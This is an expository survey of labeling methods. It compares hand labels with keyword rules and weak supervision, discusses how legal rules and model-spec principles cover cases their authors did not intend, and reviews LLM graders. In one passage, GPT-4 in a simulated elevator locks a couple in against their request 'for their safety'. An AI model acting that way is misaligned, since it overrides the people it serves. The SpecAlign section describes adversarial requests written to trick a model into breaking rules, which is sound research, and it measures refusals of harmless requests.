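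Zhu and colleagues then trained directly on small numbers of hand labels and compared the results with COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods, which used the same labels for validation. COSINE did better with fewer than five labels per class, but direct training did better on most of the classification tasks with ten. For a task with two classes, ten labels per class is 20 labels, or about seven minutes of work.

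The table shows accuracy on four of the datasets. In the "rules" columns, hand labels were used only for validation, and in the "both" columns, models were trained first on the rules' labels and then on the hand labels.

| Task (classes) | 5 per class: hand labels | Rules | Both | 50 per class: hand labels | Rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4) | 77.0% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 88.2% |
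| Movie reviews (2) | 70.5% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 88.0% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Question types (6) | 63.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 93.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% |
| Chemical–protein relations (10) | 42.0% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 72.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% |

Finding names was a partial exception. A sentence can contain several names, so Zhu and colleagues counted labeled sentences instead of labels per class. On CoNLL-03, a set of news articles with four types of name, 50 sentences were enough for direct training to overtake COSINE. On OntoNotes, which has 18 types, it took 400. Those 400 sentences are only 0.3% as many as the rules had labeled, but marking every name in a sentence takes longer than choosing one label for it.

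The "both" columns are the best evidence here for keeping the rules. With five hand labels per class, adding the rules improved question sorting by 21 points over hand labels alone. But with 50 per class, adding the rules improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

When hand labels are combined with rules, the most useful hand labels are those that contradict the rules. Results got much worse when more than 70% of the hand labels agreed with the rules, and were best when about half did. A support team with a "refund" rule should therefore look for and label thank-you notes that contain the word. If it labeled a random sample of the messages the rule covers, 80% of its labels would agree with the rule, which is too many.

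Zhu and colleagues call weak labels "no free lunch" because the person writing the rules has to know the subject and be able to program. Few people can do both, and those who can are expensive. But the study's results depend on a good pretrained model, and all eight datasets are in English. In a language without such a model, a few dozen labels may not be enough.

### Harder tasks and better rules

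*Stronger Than You Think* is a reply to this work, written by a group that includes developers of weak supervision methods. It reproduced the earlier results, finding crossover points below 200 labels on four of six WRENCH tasks, but attributed these low figures to easy tasks and poorly written rules.

The group built a new benchmark, BoxWRENCH, with more demanding tasks. Banking77 sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, and Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 categories. On both, the crossover point was above 1,000 labels. Claude9 (unrelated to Anthropic's chatbot) involves finding unfair clauses in websites' terms of service. It had only 200 labels available, and the classifier trained without rules never caught up.

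One reason is the number of classes. Banking77 has 77 types of question, so 100 labels leave many types with a single example or none. A person writing rules can cover each type with a couple of keywords, and the dataset has 209 rules in all. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation of a tool that finds personal information in text, shows the same problem. With 100 training examples, a small classifier reached an F1 of 89 at separating personal information from other text. When it also had to identify which of 17 types it had found, its F1 was 36, because it had only about six examples of each.

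Rare classes cause a similar problem. More than 90% of the Claude9 cases belong to one class, so 200 random labels include fewer than 20 examples from the other eight classes combined. The classifiers trained with and without the rules were both about 91% accurate, but accuracy mostly reflects the common class. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare ones count equally. On that measure, the classifier trained with the rules scored 58 and the other scored 35. Random sampling is partly responsible for the gap, as it was for the weak baseline in the Snorkel user study.

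Expertise also helps, as supporters of data programming would expect. A law graduate student wrote the Claude9 rules after seeing only 24 labeled examples.

On ChemProt, the chemical–protein task from WRENCH, the group improved the existing rules with advice from a neuroscience PhD student. One rule had searched for "not" and also matched "notable", so they added spaces around the word. They removed a rule for "induce" because it was too general, and changed others to check the distance between the chemical and the protein. Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but precision rose from 55% to 63%. Measured by F1, the crossover point doubled, from 800 to about 1,600. With 803 hand labels, the improved rules raised accuracy by only half a point, from 77.3% to 77.8%.

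The group also had GPT-4o write keyword rules for four of the tasks. These were less precise than the human-written rules on all four. On Banking77, for example, their precision was 62%, against 81% for the human-written rules.

Rules written for one language can also be useful in others. The MASSIVE dataset contains the same voice-assistant requests in 52 languages. The researchers machine-translated unlabeled Chinese and Japanese requests into English, ran the existing English rules on the translations, and trained classifiers on the original text with the resulting labels. The crossover point was above 1,000 in both languages. They also simulated a rarer language by using only a fifth of the Norwegian requests and filling the gap with translated English ones, and the crossover point there was above 1,500.

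Nobody had to write a new rule for this, so $T$ in the formula is close to zero and rules are worthwhile even at a low crossover point. But hand labels can carry over too, because a labeled English message keeps its label when translated. Real Chinese users may also ask for different things than the English speakers whose requests the rules were meant for.

### How many labels the rules replace

In BoxWRENCH, the classifier trained with rules gets the same hand labels as the one trained without them, so a crossover point of 1,000 means that the rules stop helping once the team has labeled 1,000 cases. It does not mean that the rules replace 1,000 labels. The results for Banking77 show how much labeling the rules save before the crossover point.

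| Hand labels | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 56.5% | 23.6% |
| 125 | 66.7% | 37.8% |
| 250 | 75.2% | 57.1% |
| 500 | 82.2% | 75.2% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 84.9% |

With the rules, 250 hand labels give the same accuracy as 500 without them, a saving of 250. With 62 labels the rules save about 190, and with 500 they save roughly 360, if accuracy rises steadily between the measured points. At 20 seconds per label, these savings amount to one to two hours of work. A person would have to write a rule every 34 seconds to finish 209 in two hours.

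The people who wrote the rules also consulted a development set of about 250 labeled examples, which the table doesn't include. A sensible team would also train on those examples, but it would still have to label them.

On Amazon31, the advantage of rules is small well before the crossover point. With about 1,450 hand labels, accuracy was 74.3% with rules and 73.6% without. The case for rules is stronger on Claude9, where 50 labels with rules matched 200 without, and a legal clause can take much longer than 20 seconds to judge. With 100 labels, the classifier trained with rules scored 48, well above the score of the one trained without rules on all 200.

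### When a large model follows written instructions

Zhu and colleagues and *Stronger Than You Think* both trained small classifiers. A team can now instead give a large language model a written definition of each class and have it label every case, which takes far less work than coding 209 rules. If the definitions take half an hour to write and another 33 minutes to check on 100 messages, the team could have labeled about 190 messages in the same time, at 20 seconds each. The definitions therefore save work if the crossover point is higher than that.

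Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labels small trained models needed to overtake large ones on eight tasks. On four tasks with 4 to 14 classes, such as sorting news, they needed 30 to 40. On three tasks with two classes they needed 350, and on a fourth, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, they needed 4,250. Several of the two-class tasks involved grammar or comprehension, which are harder to learn from a few examples than the vocabulary of sports news. This may be why they needed more labels despite having fewer classes.

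These figures are averages over many training runs, and with few labels a single run can go badly. To be fairly sure of beating the large model, a team would need 900 labels instead of 350 for movie reviews, and 6,000 instead of 4,250 for the yes-or-no questions.

Newer models have moved the crossover point in both directions. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev, a model released in September 2026 that takes a question with a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each. It needs no training on the task. DeBERTa, a small pretrained model, needed 100 to 250 labels to overtake Jev on hate speech. On HWU64, a set of requests sorted by what the user wants, it needed 2,500 to 5,000 labels, or 14 to 28 hours of labeling. On CLINC150, another set of requests, it never clearly overtook Jev, even with the full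 training set. For each request, the models chose from only 3 to 22 options, always including the right one, so these results may not hold when a model has to choose among all 64 or 150 types.

Larger models also learn more from each hand label. Iqbal and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters that overtook Jev on two of the five datasets with at most 100 labels, and on all five with at most 2,500, though only barely on CLINC150. Earlier studies measured their crossover points with RoBERTa, so those points are probably too high for a team that can train a model of this size.

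Hand labels usually have the advantage when accuracy matters more than labor. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (November 2026), Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the methods of 24 published papers with Jev, using each paper's own label definitions and test data. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all eight where the published method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but only four of the 38 where it had.

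Šuppa and Kopčan looked for the main cause of each shortfall. The most common cause, on 18 of 34 test sets, was that annotators tended to use a label in a way its name doesn't express. In a set of hateful posts, for example, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the poster's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150.

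Writing the habits down in 65 sentences and adding them to the instructions raised scores by 2.5 points. A fuller procedure raised them by 14.4 points. It used hand labels to rewrite the questions and to learn how much weight to give Jev's answers, and it sometimes showed Jev labeled examples. The difference supports the idea that people can label things they can't easily describe, although some of the larger gain came from better-worded questions.

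With 500 labels for training and several hundred more for validation, this procedure closed 72% of the gap between Jev and the published methods on the median task. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on the same labels closed 97%. The training and validation labels totaled between 876 and 1,500, which would take five to eight hours at 20 seconds each. Computing added only about $1.66 for the first method and an hour on one high-end chip for the second.

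Comparisons like these favor hand labels in one respect, because the same annotators, or others with the same instructions, usually label both the training and test data. A classifier that learns the annotators' habits scores higher on the test, even where those habits are mistakes.

Other recent results suggest that a few hundred labels are often enough. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), DeBERTa trained on 500 labeled pairs was more accurate than the best prompted model at judging which of two political texts contained more grandstanding. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small models trained on a political science task beat models 100 to 6,000 times their size that had not been trained on it, although the commercial models in that comparison, such as Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, were not the strongest available. In *Train After You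 Measure* (2026), a small model learned to sort one person's email by type. Its score rose steeply with the first labels, but additional labels stopped helping after about 300. Mu and colleagues, however, found that 518 hand-labeled completions fell well short of their rule-based rewards, so a few hundred labels are not always enough.

A team can also divide the work between Jev and people. Jev gives a confidence score with each answer, so Šuppa and Kopčan tried keeping only the high-confidence answers on six test sets where its accuracy was below the published figure. On three of them, Jev usually reached that figure while answering 41% to 87% of the cases. People would have to judge the rest for as long as new cases arrived, which is the continuing expense that Kaplow associates with standards. On the other three, which involve matching text to one of 737 cyberattack techniques, no confidence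 threshold brought Jev's accuracy up to the published figure.

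## Rules and regions that cover cases their author did not mean

A set of rules can save a team from labeling several hundred examples by hand and still mislabel every case of a certain kind, even when the team writes them carefully. Lawmakers may spend months on a statute and end up with the same problem, and legal philosophers have explained much of why this happens.

### No vehicles in the park

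In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. He argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", which resemble the standard case in some ways and differ in others. The word alone does not settle these cases, so someone has to decide them, and new inventions keep creating more of them.

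A rule that labels every message containing the word "refund" as a complaint has no borderline cases, since a message either contains the word or it doesn't. But the rule also labels thank-you notes that mention a refund as complaints, so vague words can't be the only source of boundary errors.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with examples in which a rule's words are clear but applying them gives the wrong result. Schauer (2008) reviews them in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. In one, a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In another, a railway station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train. Schauer thinks the station is the better example, because people could argue about whether a truck on a pedestal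 is still a vehicle. The passenger is certainly asleep and so has broken the rule, although its author had no such person in mind.

Fuller concluded that nobody can tell what a rule covers without knowing its purpose. Schauer disagrees, pointing out that the truck memorial in Fuller's example is troubling under a rule against vehicles in the park only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Schauer's *Formalism* (1988) makes the same point with a 5:00 p.m. filing deadline, which a candidate who files at 5:03 has missed even if a judge would like to let the candidate run. On this view, the words of a rule cover a definite set of cases, which may differ from the set its author meant. This view is more useful for labeling functions, because a program applies a condition without any information about its purpose.

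### Rules as generalizations

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization with a justification. The justification for a minimum driving age is that only responsible people should drive. Age is easier to check than responsibility, so lawmakers set the limit at 16. The rule keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not bears or pigs.

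The support team's rule uses the word "refund" as a proxy for unhappiness, much as driving laws use age as a proxy. The word is easy to check for, but the rule mislabels thank-you notes that contain it because it doesn't check whether the customer is unhappy.

Schauer adds that larger categories are more likely to be over- and under-inclusive than smaller ones. This applies to regions as well as rules. A doctor who estimates the rate of heart disease among women in their forties with a certain kind of chest pain is probably picturing a typical patient, and a wider region includes more patients who differ from that one. HALR, the region-labeling system, addresses this by splitting mixed regions, although the shares it infers by subtraction can also be wrong.

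A waiter can let a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making, in which people treat a rule as a rule of thumb and depart from it when its purpose supports a different result. In rule-based decision-making, they follow the rule even where it gives the wrong result. The law can have good reasons for deciding by rules, such as limiting the power of officials.

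A team that makes training labels usually wants the label that the rule's author would give after reading the message, so where the rule gives a different label, the rule is wrong. But the author isn't reading the messages, so the team can't easily tell how often this happens.

### Judging facts and judging violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) measured this difference for four simple rules modeled on real ones. Each rule has three conditions, and meeting any one of them is a violation. The researchers collected 2,000 photos or online comments for each rule.

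| Setting | Conditions that make something a violation | Extra violations when software applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 points |
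| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each item, 20 people who had not seen the rule answered factual questions, such as whether the dog in the photo is large. If a person said yes to any of the three conditions, software recorded a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the conditions that justified their verdict. Nobody did both tasks for the same rule.

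The software recorded more violations than people did in all four settings, although the two methods should give the same result because each rule consists only of its three conditions. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. It was largest where the facts were disputed, and was significant for 63% of meals on which at least 20% of people disagreed with the majority about the facts.

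Vague terms such as "large" don't explain this difference, since they should produce the same spread of answers in both groups. A lack of context doesn't explain it either. Balagopalan and colleagues told a further group why the factual questions were being asked, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces, and that group's answers still differed from the direct verdicts. For dogs and meals, the added context had no significant effect. Whether people gave their verdict before or after considering the conditions also made no significant difference.

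Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. If someone wrongly calls a dog large, the only harm is a bad description, but a wrong verdict could hurt the dog's owner. For 11 of the 12 conditions, people who knew the rule were less likely to say the condition was met.

Combining the conditions can magnify a small difference of this kind. Suppose that for a borderline dog, people who don't know the rule mark each condition as met 10% of the time, and people who do know it 5% of the time. If the three answers are independent, the chance of at least one "yes" is

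$$1-0.9^3 = 27\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-0.95^3 = 14\%$$

A difference of five points on each question has become a difference of 13 points in the verdict.

This experiment gives more direct evidence about boundary errors than the "refund" rule does. That rule used a word as a stand-in for unhappiness, so its errors could be due to the choice of word. In this experiment, the rule and the factual questions contain the same conditions, but people still meant something narrower by the rule than a mechanical reading would suggest.

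The people who judged violations were not necessarily right. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it. They also chose items for which at least one condition was arguably met, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary photos and comments. But if a company wants a model to decide as its staff would, labels built from factual answers will make the model too harsh.

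The researchers confirmed this by training image and text classifiers on each kind of label and testing them against people's direct verdicts. Those trained on the factual answers were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. On forum comments, where results varied a lot between training runs, switching to direct verdicts improved average accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

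OpenAI's rule-based rewards also use a formula to combine a language model's narrow judgments into one score. Balagopalan and colleagues tested only people, so a language model may not show the same difference. A developer could check this by having people judge some answers as a whole and comparing their judgments with the formula's scores.

### Sixty-eight rules in ninety minutes

If rules go wrong in predictable places, a training procedure might learn where those places are. Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, using questions that a classifier has to sort into six types, such as questions about a person, a place or a number.

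They turned each of 68 labeled questions into a rule. "How do you throw a housewarming party?" asks for a description, so its rule gives the label "description" to any question in which "how" or "what" comes just before "does", "do", "to" or "can". The rule would also give that label to "What does NASA stand for?", which asks about an abbreviation.

Writing the rules took 90 minutes, or about 80 seconds each. Together they covered 4,637 of the 4,884 unlabeled questions, but their precision was only 63.8%. For 22.5% of the questions they covered, at least two rules gave different labels. A majority vote among the rules was right on 60.9% of test questions, while a classifier trained only on the 68 labeled questions was right on 72.9%. Adding the rules' labels to the classifier's training data lowered its accuracy to 71.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

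The rules had therefore added nothing useful so far, even though they covered 95% of the questions. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this to overgeneralization. A person labels one question correctly, then writes a rule that is reliable for similar questions but also matches some very different ones.

### Learning where a rule should not apply

The repair keeps a record of which question prompted each rule. It also adds a second neural network next to the classifier. For any rule and any question that matches it, this network estimates the probability $c$ that the rule properly applies to the question. The classifier separately estimates the probability $p$ that the rule's label is correct. For each unlabeled question that a rule matches, training tries to reduce what Awasthi and colleagues call the implication loss:

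$$\text{loss} = -\ln\bigl(1 - c\,(1-p)\bigr)$$

The name comes from the logical statement that if a rule properly applies, its label is correct. The two networks together assign probability $c(1-p)$ to a case that contradicts this statement, where the rule properly applies but its label is wrong. The loss is close to zero unless that probability is high.

| Rule applies ($c$) | Rule's label is correct ($p$) | Contradiction | Loss |
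|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the networks start with the values in the middle row, training can reduce the loss on the NASA question either by making the classifier more confident that the question asks for a description or by learning that the rule doesn't apply. Ordinary training on the rule's label can reduce the loss only in the first way, which teaches the classifier the wrong answer. Its loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the rule's label, so the loss is 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1.

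The labeled questions keep training from setting every $c$ to zero, which would remove the loss by switching off all the rules. Training pushes $c$ toward 1 for the question that prompted a rule and, more gently, for other labeled questions on which the rule's label is correct. It pushes $c$ toward 0 for any labeled question on which the rule's label is wrong.

The network can learn a good deal from 68 labels because the rules overlap. The average question matches 1.8 rules, so a question that prompted one rule may also reveal a mistake in another.

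After training, Awasthi and colleagues ignored a rule wherever the network predicted that it did not apply. 98% of the labels the rules still assigned to test questions were correct. The classifier trained this way was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on the 68 examples alone. No other method they tried gained more than 0.3 points.

The gains on four other tasks were smaller. The table gives accuracy for question types, YouTube comments and incomes, and F1 for the other two tasks.

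| Task | Rules' coverage | Rules' precision | Examples alone | Change with rule labels | Change with repaired rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 95% | 63.8% | 72.9 | −1.4 | +11.7 |
| Restaurant searches | 14% | 80.7% | 73.5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Spam in YouTube comments | 87% | 78.6% | 90.9 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Spam in text messages | 40% | 97.3% | 89.0 | +3.5 | +4.2 |
| Income from census records | 100% | 84.1% | 79.4 | +0.9 | +1.7 |

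Repair helped most on the question task, where the rules covered nearly everything and were often wrong. The text-message rules were already so precise that repairing them added only 0.7 points to the gain from their unrepaired labels. In restaurant searches, where the task is to mark words as a cuisine, a price and so on, 15 rules took 45 minutes to write and covered only 14% of the words. The repair can switch a rule off but can't extend it to cases it misses, so low coverage limits the gain. An algorithm produced the census rules from 16,000 labeled records, so that result is little evidence about human effort. A method that gives suspicious labels less weight did better than repair on the census task, gaining 2.9 points.

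Keeping the question that prompted each rule mattered less than the method's name suggests. When Awasthi and colleagues removed the training signal that a rule properly applies to that question, accuracy in classifying question types fell only from 84.5% to 83.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning where rules fail.

The comparison with examples alone also does not count the 90 minutes. In that time, someone who takes 20 seconds per label could have labeled another 270 questions, and the advantage of the repaired rules shrinks as labels are added. Zhu and colleagues later did better on question types with 300 hand labels and a newer pretrained model. Awasthi and colleagues also used 500 labeled questions to choose training settings. Repair can make bad rules useful, but with a good pretrained model, labeling a few hundred questions may still be a better use of the time.

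### Adding a condition to the rule

A neural network that switches off a rule doesn't explain its decision, so the rule's author learns little from it. RuleCleaner, the system in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, instead makes readable changes to the rule itself.

One example from RuleCleaner is a rule that labels a product review as positive if it contains "star" or "stars". The rule works for "five stars" but not for "one star". Given a few labeled reviews, RuleCleaner adds a condition that makes the label negative if the review also contains the word "one". Another rule treats the word "money" as a sign of a bad review, and RuleCleaner repairs it in a similar way after seeing a labeled review in which a pool is "the best money" the reviewer ever spent.

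RuleCleaner first selects which of the rules' votes on the labeled cases to change. It changes as few as possible while ensuring that every labeled case gets enough votes, that enough of those votes are correct, and that each rule reaches a minimum accuracy. A rule may remain wrong on some labeled cases, since forcing it to be right on all of them would overfit it to a small sample. The system then searches for conditions that produce the chosen votes, favoring solutions that add few conditions. Unlike the method of Awasthi and colleagues, it can widen a rule as well as narrow it, because it can also turn an abstention into a vote.

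The person has to supply correct labels for a few dozen cases, and up to about 200 is practical. In tests on 11 datasets, this was enough to improve the labels significantly. But the system can't guarantee any improvement on unlabeled cases, because the repair also generalizes from a handful of cases and makes its own boundary errors. With the new condition in the system's own example, "Five stars, everyone should own one" gets labeled a negative review.

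### Searching for the boundary

RuleCleaner depends on whichever cases the person has labeled. *Collaborative Alignment of NLP Models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) describes software that searches for more informative cases. A user starts with a few examples of a concept, such as how to treat messages about late parcels. A small model learns the concept from these examples, while a second model learns the whole task, including everyone else's concepts. A language model then writes new messages about late parcels on which the two models disagree. The user labels these messages, both models train on the labels, and the process repeats.

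The user no longer has to think of difficult cases, which people who write rules tend to do badly. The user still has to label each case and know what they want when they see it. If both models make the same mistake about a kind of message, they don't disagree about it, so the search doesn't single it out for the user.

SpecAlign, the system in *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also removes the user from the search. It takes rules from OpenAI's model spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and selects 8 to 13 of them at a time. One language model writes requests meant to trick another into breaking a rule, and a third judges the answers. In one example, the rule is that content should be suitable for children, and the search starts with a teacher who wants a story about a magical forest for a second-grade class. If an answer breaks a rule within five attempts,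 the system shows the rules to the model being trained and has it write a second answer.

The result is a pair of answers to the same request, one that follows the rules and one that breaks them. Their content is often similar, so the model has to learn the detail that separates them. Each pair costs about four cents. Wang and colleagues selected ten sets of rules, generated 277 to 720 pairs for each set, and trained three models on them.

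Compliance with the rules, scored from 0 to 1, rose in all 30 combinations of model and selection. The average went from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests in a separate test, so they had not improved simply by becoming more cautious.

SpecAlign needs only written rules from people, so it is easy to reuse when the rules change. But it corrects only the model's departures from those rules. If the rules cover a case their author didn't mean, the judge will still enforce them, and training on the pairs will make the model apply the mistake more exactly. If the "No dogs allowed" sign were part of a model spec, this training could produce a model that very reliably turns away guide dogs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps and inconsistencies in the document limit what the method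 can achieve, and they recommend human review of the rules.

### Errors in places nobody inspects

All of these repairs depend on a person noticing a wrong verdict or another model producing a different one. If none of the labeled questions had exposed the mistake about abbreviations, and every rule that matched such questions had made it, Awasthi's second network would have had little evidence in its training data for switching those rules off. Copied rules mislead a label model for the same reason, because they make the same mistakes and so don't disagree with each other.

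A repair may not even carry over to similar errors elsewhere. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, illustrate this with made-up categories. Suppose a learner is told that a green diamond is a "dax" and that a purple diamond and a purple circle are "feps". Color accounts for all three names, so most people would call a green circle a dax. A learner that goes by overall resemblance can't decide, because the green circle shares its color with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks lean toward resemblance. So if a network has learned from cheerful thank-you notes that the "refund" rule has exceptions, it might still apply the rule to a grumpy thank-you note.

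Random checks can at least limit how many errors remain. If a person reads 100 random messages that a rule covers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a rule with that error rate would pass the check only about 5% of the time:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

A rule that covers 10,000 messages could still give up to 300 of them the wrong label, and those errors may all be of the same kind. A type that makes up one in a thousand messages has about a 90% chance of being missing from the sample. Reading 3,000 messages would reduce that chance to 5%, but at 20 seconds each it would take nearly 17 hours, and the team wrote the rule to avoid that much reading.

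A sample also contains only messages that already exist. Schauer observes that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly may fail in a situation nobody could have imagined when it was written. Suppose the company starts selling a "refund guarantee", and customers write to ask how to buy one. The rule will label all of those messages complaints, and a check made the month before would have found nothing wrong.

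## Principles that can be read in more than one way

The "refund" rule mislabels messages from customers who ask about a refund guarantee, but the team can run it to see exactly which messages it covers. Which cases a written principle covers depends on how the reader interprets it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) compares applying a principle to interpreting a legal text. The reader has to decide which facts matter, how broadly to take the words and how much weight to give competing principles.

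Suppose the support team now has a chatbot that replies to customers and a grader that checks the replies. One principle is to apologize for serious delays, but "serious" is vague, so one grader might apply the principle to a parcel that is three days late while another might not.

Principles can also conflict. The team wants replies to be honest and reassuring, and a customer asks whether a parcel that went missing two months ago will turn up. It almost certainly won't, and the list of principles doesn't rank honesty and reassurance.

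Finally, different models can interpret the same principle differently. The team has a principle against giving legal advice, and its grader has always accepted replies that mention the legal right to return goods within 14 days. After the team switches to a newer model, the grader rejects those replies, even though the wording of the principle hasn't changed.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple asked to go down to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. It later released them on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

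### Vague terms

To measure how much readings vary, He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and reworded each as a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open-weight language models then judged whether the answers in real chatbot conversations met each requirement. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, about universal equality and humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

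This is a strict test, because a single dissenter counts as disagreement. Five independent judges that each gave the usual verdict 87% of the time would still split on half of the conversations:

$$0.87^5 \approx 0.50$$

Some of the disagreement probably also comes from conversations that have nothing to do with the principle. An answer about a spreadsheet formula doesn't address universal equality, so a judge has to guess whether saying nothing about it is a violation.

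He and colleagues also compared each model's usual verdicts with those it gave when told to read a principle narrowly or broadly. All five models leaned toward broad readings on average. But for a few principles, such as avoiding offense to non-Western cultures, most leaned toward narrow ones. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will read one principle from how it reads the rest.

### Principles in conflict

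Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often principles conflict in two sets of answer pairs that people had compared for safety training. They used 21 principles from an Anthropic project that asked the public for suggestions. For each pair, GPT-4o decided which answer, if either, each principle favored. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs. On the rest, either every principle that favored an answer favored the same one, or no principle favored either answer.

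When principles conflict, whoever labels the pair decides which one to follow, and the label doesn't record the reason. In Constitutional AI, the grader applies one randomly drawn principle to each comparison, so the label can depend on which principle is drawn. Buyl and colleagues propose tracking how often an annotator favors each principle over another, which would at least show which principles the annotator prioritizes. Developers could also make principles more specific, but then more pairs might fall under no principle, which is also a drawback of narrowing a keyword rule.

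Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for conflicts between values. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs.

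Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favored each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each value's scores across models and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. At their threshold of 1.5, at least two models must differ by three points or more. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

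Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models, including o3, against OpenAI's model spec, using Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself as judges. All five models broke the spec on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. This is surprising, because more varied answers should be more likely to include an acceptable one. They conclude that the spec itself is often at fault.

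The numbers alone aren't enough to establish that, since a very difficult request could also make all five models fail. The individual cases are better evidence. Under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid providing dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, refusing can break the first instruction and answering can break the second.

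The judges often disagreed too, with any two of them giving the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided one. OpenAI's o3 passed the curriculum because it found no false statements in it. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Both verdicts are defensible because the spec's accuracy requirement leaves unclear whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

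### Turning choices into principles and back

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on the model or procedure that applies a set of principles. They used inverse constitutional AI, a method that takes people's choices between answers and infers a list of principles that might explain them. If the list is a good explanation, applying it to new pairs of answers should reproduce people's choices.

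A language model first looks at pairs of answers, along with people's choices, and proposes principles. A model then takes each principle separately and marks which answer the principle favors in each pair, or that it doesn't apply. Finally, either a simple majority vote or a language model that reads the whole list combines up to 30 of these votes into one choice.

The method used to combine the principles into a final judgment can change the result. Suppose a list favors bullet points, professional language and factual accuracy. One answer has bullet points and professional language but is inaccurate, and the other is accurate but has neither. A majority vote across the principles picks the first answer by two to one. A language model given the same list will probably pick the second, because it has learned elsewhere that accuracy matters more, even though the list doesn't rank its principles.

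Clifford and colleagues ran this process with six models on three datasets. They also tried refining the principles by discarding those that rarely applied or were often wrong, and rewriting mediocre ones using examples where those principles had failed. Many refined principles contained exceptions. For example, one was to give specific details unless the user wants a short answer.

| Average result | Original principles | Refined principles |
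|---|---|---|
| Language model's choices match people's | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote's choices match people's | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Language model and majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |
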